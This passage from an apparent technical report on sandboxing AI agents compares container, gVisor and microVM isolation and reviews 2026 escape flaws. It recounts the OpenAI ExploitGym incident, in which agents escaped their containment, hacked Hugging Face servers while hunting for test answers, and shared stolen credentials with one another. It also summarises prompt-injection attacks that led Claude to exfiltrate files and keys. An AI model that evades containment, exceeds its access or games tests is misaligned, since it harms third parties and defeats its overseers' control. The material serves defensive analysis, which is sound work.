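Every task in the benchmark included a weakness, so the scores do not show how often a model escapes from a correctly configured and patched container. The models were also instructed to escape and had explicit permission to do so, so the results do not show how often a model would try during ordinary work. There was little monitoring, and nobody intervened when a run began to look like an attack. Marchand and colleagues warn against reading the scores as the likelihood of a compromise in a defended system. They also note that their agents were fairly simple, and that web search or persistent memory might have raised the scores. The test did not include breaking out of the surrounding virtual machine.

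In discussing its first results, the paper describes correctly configured, up-to-date container runtimes as appropriate isolation for current models, but its conclusion tells developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. The two statements are compatible if "plain Docker" means whatever settings a developer happens to have. However, the first statement is based on the models finding no new vulnerabilities in the tests. An easier way out was always available in those tests, and a model that can use a known weakness has little reason to look for an unknown one.

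Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, a smaller test, has eight escape challenges, seven with an unsafe setting and one with a default Docker container that has no deliberately added weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, failed to escape from the default container. Gemini, GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini each solved five of the other seven challenges. All three failed the same two, one of them because the container lacked files needed for the exploit, so the test does little to separate strong models from weak ones. Success required writing to the host, which is stricter than reading a file, but the instructions included hints. One failure by one older model is very weak evidence that default containers prevent escapes.

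Vendors have begun to use the benchmark in their marketing. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the company ran every scenario against its own isolation product and recorded no escapes from a properly configured deployment. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked this claim. Edera also describes the original results as escapes from standard Docker isolation, although the researchers had added weaknesses to the containers. Rashidi found that studies almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so deployers have little independent evidence for judging such claims.

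Deployers can run some of these tests themselves. Inspect Evals explains how to point SandboxBench at a custom container configuration, so they could test a current model against the settings they use. An escape would reveal a weakness that needs fixing. A "contained" result is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the sandbox blocked the attempt or that the model never made a competent one.

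## How user-space kernels and microVMs move the boundary

The stronger sandbox designs give generated code a kernel other than the host's. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, runs that kernel as an ordinary program, while a microVM boots a complete Linux kernel on virtual hardware.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) relies on this separation. In its notice on the runc vulnerabilities of November 2025, AWS (2025) said that it does not consider containers a security boundary and does not use them to isolate customers from one another. Its Lambda and Fargate services run in microVMs under Firecracker, an open-source virtual machine monitor (VMM). A VMM is the host program that runs a microVM and emulates its devices.

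### Reading the spreadsheet

When the sales script in a standard container makes a system call to read its file, the host's kernel handles the entire request. It copies the file's contents into the script's memory, from the page cache if a recent copy is there and otherwise from the disk.

Under gVisor, the same call goes to a program called the Sentry, which keeps its own records of open files, processes and memory. For a file stored on the host, a second program, the Gofer, gives the Sentry access to the sandbox's folders, and the Sentry reads the data with its own system calls. The host's kernel still fetches the bytes, but the Sentry's code determines which requests the kernel receives. A script normally has to take over the Sentry before it can attack the host's kernel, and a seccomp filter limits which system calls the Sentry can make.

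In a Firecracker microVM, the call goes to the guest kernel. If the file is in the guest kernel's page cache, as it often is, nothing leaves the virtual machine. Otherwise, the guest's disk driver writes a request for numbered blocks into memory it shares with Firecracker and signals that the request is ready. KVM, the part of the host's kernel that uses the processor's virtualization features, passes the signal to Firecracker. Firecracker then reads those blocks from a disk-image file on the host and copies them into the guest's memory, without receiving the spreadsheet's name.

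Measurements by Andronchik and Lokhmakov show how much work stays inside a microVM. They ran a trivial command 100 times, then a Python program that loads pandas and NumPy. Firecracker made 15,652 system calls to the host for the trivial command and 16,658 for the Python program. In a container, the same change raised the total from 59,705 to 908,163, because the host's kernel had to handle every call Python made.

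### Sending a packet

The designs have more in common when the script sends its totals over a network. In a container, the host's kernel divides the data into packets, addresses them, applies its firewall rules and passes them to the network card. In gVisor, the Sentry builds the packets with its own networking code and writes them to a virtual interface, and the host's kernel forwards them from there.

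In a microVM, the guest kernel builds each outgoing packet and places it in the queue of a virtual network card. Firecracker takes the packet from the queue and writes it to a TAP device, a network interface on the host that receives packets from a program instead of a cable. The host's kernel then reads the packet's headers and forwards it.

When a guest reads a file, Firecracker makes a simple request to the host's kernel for part of a disk image. When the guest sends a packet, Firecracker passes the kernel data that the guest composed, and the kernel has to interpret it. The most serious microVM escape of 2026 involved a fault in how the kernel interprets such data.

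### KVM, the VMM and the jailer

KVM lets the guest's code run directly on the processor and takes control back when the guest does something that needs the host, such as signalling a device. Because KVM is part of the host's kernel, a fault in it can give a guest control of the whole machine.

The VMM is most exposed through its virtual devices, because it must read requests that hostile code may have written. Firecracker limits this risk by emulating very few devices, mainly a disk, a network card and a serial port. An attacker who exploits one of them gains control of the Firecracker process, which is still an ordinary process on the host.

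Firecracker comes with a program, the jailer, that adds a second barrier for an attacker who breaks out of the virtual machine. Before the virtual machine starts, the jailer puts Firecracker in its own namespaces, restricts it to a small directory and switches it to an unprivileged user. Firecracker also installs a seccomp filter on itself. Containers use much the same methods to isolate the programs they run.

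A product may also put a container inside the microVM. In Vercel's Sandbox service, each sandbox has its own Firecracker microVM and guest kernel, and a container inside the microVM runs the customer's code. Vercel treats the microVM as the security boundary and assumes the code is fully hostile. A customer who sees only the container could easily underestimate the isolation.

Among other VMMs, Cloud Hypervisor supports a wider range of devices than Firecracker, and libkrun is a library that developers build into their own programs. Kata Containers connects a VMM to Kubernetes so that each pod (a group of containers that run together) gets a virtual machine with its own guest kernel. Platform teams can keep their existing container images with Kata.

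### What the extra kernel costs

A microVM takes longer to start than a container because it has to boot a kernel before it can start a process. Providers can hide the delay by keeping sandboxes running in reserve. Narasimha describes how Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, does this with "pre-warmed pools", because creating a new sandbox for every session is practical only if it is available quickly. The idle sandboxes still use memory and processor capacity.

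Every microVM also needs memory for its own kernel, and the VMM gives the guest a fixed allotment. In tests by Andronchik and Lokhmakov on a server with 64 gigabytes of memory, the default allotment was about half a gigabyte in two products and more than 18 gigabytes in a third. These figures are limits, not measured use, but they show that a default can determine how many sandboxes fit on a machine.

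MicroVMs are more compatible than gVisor because most Linux programs run unchanged on a real Linux kernel. gVisor reimplements Linux's behaviour and leaves some of it out. The Sentry does not allow io_uring, a fast interface for file and network operations, even though many server programs can use it. Attackers have repeatedly exploited io_uring, so leaving it out also improves security. gVisor is also slower for programs that make many system calls. A script that mostly adds up sales would barely be affected, but installing a package with thousands of small files might take noticeably longer.

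GPUs are difficult for both designs because programs control them through large, complicated drivers. A microVM can receive a whole physical GPU, but this keeps other guests from using the card and exposes its hardware to the guest. gVisor can forward requests to the driver on the host, which exposes the driver. Firecracker's short list of devices suits the spreadsheet task but is a disadvantage for running models inside the sandbox.

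### Five products on one server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's May 2026 study is the most detailed public comparison of these designs in agent products. It does not appear to have been peer reviewed, though they published their code. They created each sandbox with default settings. In their threat model, one operator runs untrusted code on trusted infrastructure. They excluded attacks between tenants, hardware side-channels and attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, so the results are of limited use to someone choosing a shared host.

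| Product | Isolation engine | Different host system calls made | Host system calls the engine's filter allows | Risky kernel features reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | 8 | Unknown (filter on 32 of 33 threads) | 12 of 14 |
| E2B | Firecracker | 13 | 55 | 7 of 14 |
| microsandbox | libkrun | 25 | No filter | 11 of 14 |
| gVisor | gVisor | 41 | 84 | 5 of 14 |
| Daytona | runc | 62 | No filter | 11 of 14 |

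The first column of figures shows how many kinds of system call reached the host's kernel while the Python program ran. All three microVM products used fewer than gVisor, and gVisor used fewer than the container. These counts cover only normal operation. If attackers took over the engine, only the filter would limit which calls they could make. A hijacked Firecracker process could use 55 system calls and a hijacked Sentry 84. libkrun made only 25 kinds of call in the test, but without a filter it could have made any of the 400 or so that Linux offers.

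Even the filter's limit is a rough measure, because one permitted call, such as writing a packet to a TAP device, can run a great deal of kernel code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov acknowledge that a small surface restricts which code an attacker can reach but does not indicate how many faults that code contains.

The last column counts how many of the 14 catalogued features a program inside the sandbox could reach, whether in the host's kernel or the guest's. By that count, arrakis, a microVM product, looks slightly worse than Daytona, a container product. But the program reaches those features in the host's kernel in Daytona, and generally in the guest's kernel in arrakis. A successful attack on the guest's kernel gives control of a virtual machine that the attacker was already inside.

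The paper attributes E2B's low score to Firecracker's strict filter. That explanation is doubtful because the filter restricts Firecracker's own system calls to the host, while a program inside the guest makes its calls to the guest kernel. E2B's guest image seems a more likely cause, since it gives ordinary users access to fewer devices than the other two microVM products do. gVisor's score is easier to explain, because the Sentry doesn't implement several of the features.

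Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a kernel flaw from 2026, lets an ordinary program become root, and it endangers other tenants when they share a kernel. E2B told customers in *Not affected by Copy Fail. Here's why* that its sandboxes were unaffected by design. That claim fits the architecture as far as other tenants and the host are concerned. Andronchik and Lokhmakov explain more precisely that whether such a flaw applies to a microVM depends on the guest kernel the operator has chosen. If that kernel is vulnerable, a script could still become root inside its own sandbox, which matters because some attacks on the VMM require root in the guest.

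### How a product can weaken its engine

The three microVM products differ considerably in how they confine the VMM. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked each product for seven protections, including seccomp, AppArmor, user namespaces and dropped capabilities, though they could not test SELinux on their server. E2B applied two by default, arrakis one and microsandbox none. libkrun leaves this hardening to the operator, who can add it from outside by changing how the service starts. Andronchik and Lokhmakov established that each protection can be added, but not that the sandbox still works afterwards. They suspect that user namespaces in particular may block a VMM's access to KVM.

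They also found that all five engines ran as root on the host. In the three microVM products, the VMM also had every Linux capability. The jailer is meant to prevent this, so a self-hosted E2B installation with default settings had a strong engine but lacked an important part of its intended protection. E2B's hosted service may be configured differently.

Daytona has the opposite problem, because its engine, runc, supports more protection than the product allows. runc supports all seven protections when its configuration requests them, but Daytona's runner, the program that starts its containers, hard-coded privileged mode. This removed the seccomp filter, switched off AppArmor, ruled out user namespaces and disabled a flag that stops programs from gaining extra rights. Operators could not restore any of the four through settings.

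A fifth protection, a limit on the number of processes, was unavailable for a separate reason. The runner had no setting for it, though the authors judged that a developer could add one with one new field and one line of code. Removing privileged mode would take more work because other parts of the runner depend on it. Only Daytona's developers, or an operator willing to maintain a modified copy, could make either change.

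The finding applies to the self-hosted product in May 2026. Outsiders may no longer be able to check whether it still holds, because Daytona moved its code into private repositories in June, according to *SideKernel*. *SideKernel* also lists the product as offering both shared-kernel and microVM isolation, so a customer of the hosted service should ask which kind a given sandbox uses and whether it runs in privileged mode.

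Versions matter too. The self-hosted E2B in the study used Firecracker 1.14.1, which falls within the range affected by one of the year's advisories.

### Advisories for Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor

That advisory concerns CVE-2026-5747, a fault in Firecracker's optional use of PCI to connect virtual devices to a guest. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), someone with root in the guest could crash Firecracker or potentially run code on the host. Running code would also require, for example, a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. The fault affects versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0, and is fixed in 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. Operators who never turned on the PCI option were not exposed, and others could turn it off with some loss of speed. AWS reported that none of its own services was affected, and credited Anthropic with finding the fault.

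CVE-2026-1386 is a flaw in the jailer, which could follow a misleading link and overwrite a file on the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov classify it as an escape. That label seems too broad, because the jailer runs on the host before the guest starts, so code in the guest would not normally be able to plant the link. The flaw matters more where an attacker already has some access to the host.

The year's most serious VMM advisory is probably CVE-2026-45782, a fault in Cloud Hypervisor's virtual disk. Unlike Firecracker's PCI fault, it affects the default configuration. The project rates its severity at 8.9 out of 10 and warns that an attacker could develop it into a full escape from the guest to the host. A member of the security team at Qubes OS, an operating system built around virtual machines, reported the fault, and a Meta engineer fixed it. Twelve weeks earlier, another Cloud Hypervisor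 advisory had described a way for a disk image to disclose data from the host. Two official databases scored that earlier fault 7.2 and 9.1 because only one of them classed it as exploitable over a network.

CVE-2026-5747 and CVE-2026-45782 were potential escapes when the study appeared. Each could corrupt the VMM's memory, but nobody had published a complete attack that took control of the host. The study presents the two Firecracker advisories as Firecracker's first in the escape class, although its own history includes a potential escape from before 2021.

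In the two years to May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted four advisories for runc, all for escapes. gVisor had three, none for an escape; its only recorded escape was in 2018. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had two each. libkrun had none, but they leave it out of their ranking because researchers may not have examined it. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 over the same period. Only a fraction of these could help code leave a sandbox, but every engine runs on that kernel, so counting only the engine's own advisories leaves out much of the risk.

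### PwnEscape

In August 2026, Vercel offered rewards to anyone who could break out of its Sandbox service. Paulos Yibelo, a researcher at the security company pwn.ai, read memory belonging to the host. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reported that when the news came out in early October, Vercel's chief executive described the discovery as a flaw in KVM. The technical details later showed that the fault, now known as CVE-2026-99999 or PwnEscape, was in the host kernel's IPv4 code, and that KVM and Firecracker were both working correctly.

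The faulty code handles packets that arrive from a guest through a TAP device. The kernel could change part of a packet after checking it but still rely on the earlier check. A guest could use the mismatch to read and alter host memory. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that kernel developers traced the fault to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008.

Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that Vercel confirmed a leak of host memory in production, but that the researchers took full control of a host only on their own machines. Their tests also crashed one server and the virtual machines on it. When the article was written, nobody had publicly established any malicious use of the flaw in production.

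iTnews points out that Yibelo ran Firecracker 1.16.1 directly as root and without the jailer for the full escape, which is not how production systems are meant to run it. The jailer would have limited what he could do with the Firecracker process after taking it over. The demonstration doesn't show whether the jailer would also have contained this flaw. An attacker who can alter the host kernel's memory may also be able to alter the records the kernel uses to enforce the jailer's restrictions. His setup was still closer to real deployments than it might seem, since the VMMs in the May study ran as root with every capability.

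AWS announced on 15 October that EC2, Lambda and Fargate were not affected and that customers of those services needed to do nothing. Vercel Sandbox also runs on Amazon's hardware, but Vercel rents whole bare-metal servers and runs its own host kernel on them. AWS's assurance therefore covers the services AWS operates, not a sandbox another company has built on a rented server. A deployer who knew only that its provider "runs on AWS" could have wrongly concluded that the assurance covered its sandbox.

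Anyone else who ran KVM hosts with the affected kind of network device had to install a corrected kernel and restart, because no change inside a guest could help. The networking maintainers accepted a fix on 8 October, and it reached the main Linux code on 14 October, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*. The kernel's developers also added it to older release lines that still receive updates, including 6.1.190, 6.12.113 and 6.18.57.

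By the end of October, Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released corrected packages, and Red Hat had done so for some products. SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs. Among hosting companies, Netcup began restarting its servers, while Hetzner installed a temporary filter that avoided an immediate restart. Gerke reports that Michael Tsirkin, the developer responsible, described the fix as an additional safeguard, with a fuller check of incoming packet information to follow.

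The Linux kernel's security team rated the flaw 9.3, or critical. Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE rated it 8.8 because they assumed that an attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. That requirement makes little difference to a host for agents, where generated code often runs as root, as it does by default in arrakis and microsandbox.

The discovery also bears on whether AI models can find new sandbox escapes as well as use known ones. Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine to find the flaw, which had been in Linux for 18 years, and reported spending less than $700 on the model over three days. The model did not find the escape unaided, since the researchers chose the direction, tested its hypotheses and confirmed the results. The $700 excludes the researchers' time, but it is still small compared with the $50,000 reward that Vercel paid.

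### Virtual machines inside virtual machines

Two of KVM's faults in 2026 depended on nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. The first, Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), had been in Linux since 2010. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* explains that most standard deployments never use the faulty code, but that nested virtualization brings it back into use. The researcher who found the flaw demonstrated a working exploit, and a patch is available.

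The second, CVE-2026-99312, affects only hosts with AMD processors. According to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*, researchers with root in a guest read about 127 gigabytes of memory on a host at DigitalOcean, a cloud company, and made a small, controlled change to it. Corrected kernels came out on 17 November. By 25 November, Debian 13 had the fix, but Debian 12 and the supported Ubuntu releases from 22.04 onwards were still vulnerable.

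Most generated scripts have no reason to start a virtual machine, so for ordinary agent work this feature adds risk and little benefit. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* recommends turning it off on AMD hosts until a corrected kernel is available. Switching to that kernel requires a restart.

In May, Andronchik and Lokhmakov had found that arrakis exposed KVM to ordinary programs inside its default guest. They confirmed the interface was live but did not try to create a virtual machine through it. This exposure is one of the 12 risky features counted in arrakis's score. Their server had an AMD processor and ran Ubuntu 24.04, and arrakis ran its workload as root, so the installation appears to have met the published conditions for CVE-2026-99312 six months before the fix. The operator of such a host can remove the exposure by disabling nested virtualization, and arrakis's developers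 could remove it for everyone by changing the default.

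## When code gets out without breaking the isolation engine

Code can also leave a sandbox through deliberate openings. Without them, the sandbox would be useless to the employee with the sales spreadsheet, because the script has to read the file, return its totals and perhaps download a library. Each opening gives the code some authority beyond the trust boundary, and the isolation engine cannot detect whether the code is using that authority as its owner intended.

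| Channel | Authority it carries through the boundary | Who usually opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Use of every function at each allowed destination, and possibly that destination's own connections | The deployer, or the provider through a default list |
| Shared folders | Reading the host's files, and often changing them | The deployer chooses the folder, and the provider's software shares it |
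| Credentials | Whatever the account behind the key may do | The deployer |
| Control interfaces | The powers of the service that receives the commands | The deployer by sharing one, or the framework by leaving one within reach |
| Output that other programs use | The rights of the program that later runs or loads it | The maker of that program, or the person who runs the file |

### Openings in everyday products

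A list of approved destinations limits where code can send data, but it also lets the code use everything available at those destinations. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example from Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so they were on its approved list. Someone outside the company showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Deployers could not have removed the destination without disabling the product, so Anthropic had to fix the problem. It added a proxy that accepts only the session's own access token.

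A deployer who restricts access to a shared folder relies on the sandbox software to enforce the restriction. Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in its own microVM and lets an operator attach a folder as read-only. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), Docker applied that restriction inside the guest but not at the host's end of the connection, so code in the sandbox could still write to the folder. The operator had chosen the right setting, but only Docker could make it work. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) lists versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 as affected.

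Credentials are exposed whenever the code can read the file that holds them. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving the coding agent Claude Code a prompt asking it to send out cloud keys stored on the machine. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the prompt came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the theft.

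*The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, by Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel of Pillar Security (2026), covers the last two channels. It describes seven ways around the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. One of the seven involved a control interface. Agents in three of the tools could send commands to the Docker service on the developer's machine, which then did work the agents were not allowed to do. In four of the other escapes, the agent changed a project file it was allowed to change, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file or followed its instructions.

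Cohen and colleagues say that in "almost every case" the agent only had to write something, which seems to overstate what their own list shows. Pillar also sells a product that monitors such handovers. The vendors' responses still support the findings, since Cursor fixed all three flaws that affected it alone and OpenAI paid a reward for one in Codex. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their priority because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. In these cases, the maker of the coding tool can do more than the developer, for example by applying the agent's restrictions to the helper programs that read its files.

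### The package service in OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its commercial products so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but the agents could install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory was connected to the internet so that it could fetch packages for them from public sources.

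The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it contact other sites for them. They then ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by using login credentials left exposed online and weaknesses in the company's systems. OpenAI says the models attacked Hugging Face because they were searching for the test's answers and inferred that it might hold them.

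Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026), by the company's president, argues that the permitted service was the escape path. OpenAI's chronology supports this for the route to Hugging Face. Agents were online through Artifactory by 8 July. On 9 July, two agents separately gained root in the virtual machine that contained their sandbox, which looks like an escape in the strict sense. One of them tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it until it also went through Artifactory. Breaking out of the sandbox was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for getting online.

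However, the incident as a whole included isolation failures. On 19 July, agents used a published kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of the machine beneath it. The attack on Hugging Face had ended by then, and OpenAI treats this activity as separate.

Artifactory also weakened the separation between sandboxes, because OpenAI had given many of them the same login for the service. Agents working on unrelated tasks used it to leave each other messages, and later to share techniques and stolen credentials. They could have cooperated this way even if every sandbox had a perfect isolation engine.

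Only JFrog could fix Artifactory's code. It released a version whose notes list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Nobody could have installed those fixes before the attack, because the flaws were unknown. As the host's operator, OpenAI could still have limited which requests the agents could send to Artifactory and what Artifactory could contact.

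OpenAI also had warnings. An internal team noticed disallowed internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory to send messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. When Artifactory failed in early July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The company rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to JFrog. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents got back online the next day through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

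GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), published two weeks before OpenAI's full report, describes an agent that got out within an hour. That may be accurate for a single run, but agents had been probing Artifactory since the spring, and OpenAI trained some of those involved in July while the earlier route was open. The hour is therefore not a reliable estimate of how long a model needs to defeat an unfamiliar package service.

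Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says some workloads needed to install packages, but it removed Artifactory from that research environment after the incident.

#### The sandbox outside OpenAI

The agents also used a sandbox unrelated to OpenAI's tests. A customer of Modal, one of the hosted providers that OpenAI's Agents SDK supports, was running an application for CyberGym, another cybersecurity test. The application accepted requests without authentication. The agents gained root inside the customer's container and worked from there. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face called it an "attack launchpad".

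In remarks to Reuters quoted by Willison, Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes, and that neither Modal's platform nor its isolation was compromised. OpenAI's report says the agents ran code in the customer's own container and did not compromise the platform. Docker, which sells a competing product, also says the platform was not compromised. These statements are not an independent inspection of Modal's machines, but no published account contradicts them.

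The customer could have closed the opening by requiring authentication. Modal's boundary did not protect Hugging Face, because the attack left the sandbox over an ordinary internet connection.

Most of the detail about what happened inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI. CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour. The link between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations is better supported, because Hugging Face had found OpenAI's Artifactory host name in its own evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to Docker's summary, and found no sign that the attackers had altered public models or datasets.

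OpenAI responded by requiring every workload in the affected environment to run in a microVM and, at first, blocking all outgoing traffic. The microVMs make failures like those of 9 and 19 July less likely, but they would not have closed the route through Artifactory. Closing that route required the network change.

### SharedRoot in Claude Cowork

A microVM's protection also depends on what the provider shares with it. When Cowork runs on a user's own computer, it executes code in a Linux virtual machine. According to Anthropic, this machine can access only the folder the user selects and a settings folder on the host, and credentials stay in the host's keychain. If Claude misbehaved, it could damage the selected folder, but the design was meant to keep everything else out of its reach until the user connected other services.

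Researchers at Accomplish AI reported that the Mac version did not work that way. They told The Hacker News that Cowork shared the Mac's entire file system with the virtual machine, with write access, and hid it from every guest account except root. A known flaw in the guest's kernel let ordinary code become root, then read and change any file on the Mac that the logged-in user could. The researchers connected one folder, sent one short message and saw no permission prompt. They named the finding SharedRoot.

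The hypervisor worked as designed, and the code never had to attack it. The guest's kernel had a flaw that Linux developers could fix, and Anthropic could install the fix in the image it supplies. Cowork's own software also shared far too much, and only Anthropic could change that. Under the definition used so far, SharedRoot still counts as an escape through an unsafe setting.

Restricting the shared folder matters more than fixing the kernel. Oren Yomtov, who led the research, argues that another flaw of the same kind will always appear, so a product that relies on the guest's kernel to protect the host's files will keep becoming vulnerable. The argument is persuasive because an attacker who takes over a guest should still have to defeat the hypervisor to reach the host's files, but in Cowork the guest already had access to them. Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the connected folders,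 or at least making the rest read-only.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no specific fix, according to The Hacker News. The latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which takes the user's Mac out of reach, but people who choose to run it locally are still exposed. Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 Mac users ran local sessions before the change and could have been affected, though nobody has reported an attack on any of them.

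The decision is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the product. A vendor may set its own rules for accepting reports, but Anthropic said it built the virtual machine to contain Claude if the model misbehaved, and SharedRoot starts with code inside that machine.

Anthropic had a better reason to reject a separate report about Cowork on Windows, in which the security company Armadin described a way to run commands as root inside the sandbox and remove its network restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Anthropic rejected the report because an attacker would first need to run code on the host. Someone who can already do that has less need to exploit the sandbox, but the same reasoning would not justify dismissing SharedRoot.

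The hidden share did not appear among the folders the user had connected, so an employee who connected only the sales folder would have followed Anthropic's advice and still exposed the whole Mac. Administrators can restrict which folders users connect, but that would not have removed the share, which Cowork itself had created. Their realistic choices were to use cloud execution or run Cowork on a machine with nothing valuable on it.

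### The credential flaw in Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes keeps the user's keys outside the sandbox, and a proxy on the host adds them to outgoing requests. For this to be safe, the proxy must send each key only to the services the user approved for it.

Until 30 November 2026, that check had a flaw. PCQuest reports that a change to a third-party agent kit, the package that sets up an agent with its software and permissions, could cause the proxy to send credentials to a destination the developer had not approved, without asking again. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw, CVE-2026-136998. It affects versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0, which fixed it.

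This bypass involved neither the microVM nor its kernel. Thirteen service integrations shared the faulty code, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. A stolen key for an AI service could leave its owner with a large bill, while a GitHub key might give access to private source code, depending on its permissions. The demonstration used a test Anthropic credential, and the published findings do not establish widespread exploitation.

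Docker had to fix the proxy, and has done so. Deployers have to install the new version and replace any key that may have leaked. They should also check which kits they use and what has changed in them. A user who approved a kit had reason to think the approval covered only the destinations shown at the time.

Docker had already corrected two faults in the network channel of the same product. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes an approved list that covered web traffic but not the lookups that turn a site's name into an address, even though a lookup can carry data out. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) covers a block on ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, that stopped working after a restart. Together with the folder and credential flaws, these make four faults published in 2026 in the rules around the microVM, so a deployer who asks only about the virtual machine will miss much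 of what can go wrong. The count isn't evidence that Docker's product is weaker than others, since it also depends on how closely researchers look and how openly a vendor publishes.

### Controls for each channel

The narrowest useful network rule allows only particular operations at a destination. GitLab recommends blocking the parts of a package service that clients don't need for downloads, such as its administration functions, and letting the service connect only to the registries it serves. A separate firewall should enforce that connection limit, because agents in the OpenAI incident gained administrator rights over Artifactory and could have changed settings stored there. Code can also send data out through an approved registry that accepts uploads, so a sandbox that only installs packages should only be allowed to download. GitLab also advises treating any internal service that untrusted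 code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

Shared folders should contain only what the task needs. The sales script could receive a read-only copy of one spreadsheet and write its totals to a separate empty folder. The host has to enforce these limits, because code that compromises the guest can bypass any restriction that exists only there. A table of totals that the sandbox returns is fairly harmless if a program reads it as data, but project settings and scripts should be reviewed before anything outside the sandbox uses them.

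Credentials should cover one task and expire soon after it. Anthropic gives each Cowork virtual machine a limited session token that it can revoke without affecting the user's own login. Giving each sandbox its own login, with access to a separate area, would also have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to share a message board.

Short-lived credentials offer limited protection against a fast attacker. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so a key that lasted a day would have remained valid throughout. A key that lasted an hour would have expired, but an attacker who still controlled the server might have collected its replacement. Docker also acknowledges that short-lived credentials expire during long tasks and that strict network rules break legitimate installations, which tempts teams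 to loosen both.

Generated code should have no access to the host's control interfaces, including the Docker socket and the cloud services that give a machine its credentials. If a task needs one operation from such an interface, a small program on the host can provide only that operation. Docker's president does this for an agent that works with an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board. The agent can request defined actions but cannot use the device directly. The host program accepts requests from untrusted code and acts with the host's authority, so it becomes part of the trust boundary and needs the same scrutiny that OpenAI's package service turned out to need.

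## How responsibility is divided between framework, provider and deployer

Most agent frameworks use sandboxes built by others. The framework defines a few operations, such as starting an environment, running a command and copying a file. For each provider, a piece of code called a backend translates these operations into that provider's own commands. The model and the rest of the framework work the same way whichever backend the deployer chooses.

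Suppose Hermes Agent uses its Docker backend to process the sales spreadsheet. The model calls Hermes's terminal tool to run the script, and the backend turns the request into Docker commands, with flags for memory, capabilities and shared folders. Docker and runc set up the container, and the host's kernel enforces the container's limits. With the Modal backend, Hermes sends its request to Modal over the internet, and Modal chooses the machine, kernel and isolation engine.

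Nous Research, which develops Hermes, cannot repair the kernel in either case. But its code writes many of the settings that Docker or Modal receives, and an isolation engine applies those settings even when they are unsafe.

### Settings the framework controls

A framework's developers first decide whether code runs in a sandbox by default. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Configuration*, Hermes Agent's default backend is "local", which runs commands directly on the user's machine with no isolation. Someone who installs Hermes and changes nothing therefore relies on Hermes's checks for dangerous commands. The alternatives include Docker, a remote server, and the hosted services Modal, Daytona and Vercel Sandbox.

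Nous Research supplies fairly strict settings for deployers who run Hermes in Docker. Hermes drops every Linux capability, then restores the few that package managers and shared folders need, and it stops programs from gaining extra rights. It also limits the container to 256 processes and, by default, to one processor and 5 gigabytes of memory.

Network access is less strict. A Hermes container can reach the network unless the deployer turns this off, whereas Anthropic's example of a hardened container has no network connection and sends its requests through a proxy on the host. The Hermes default suits an agent that installs packages, but the sales script doesn't need network access.

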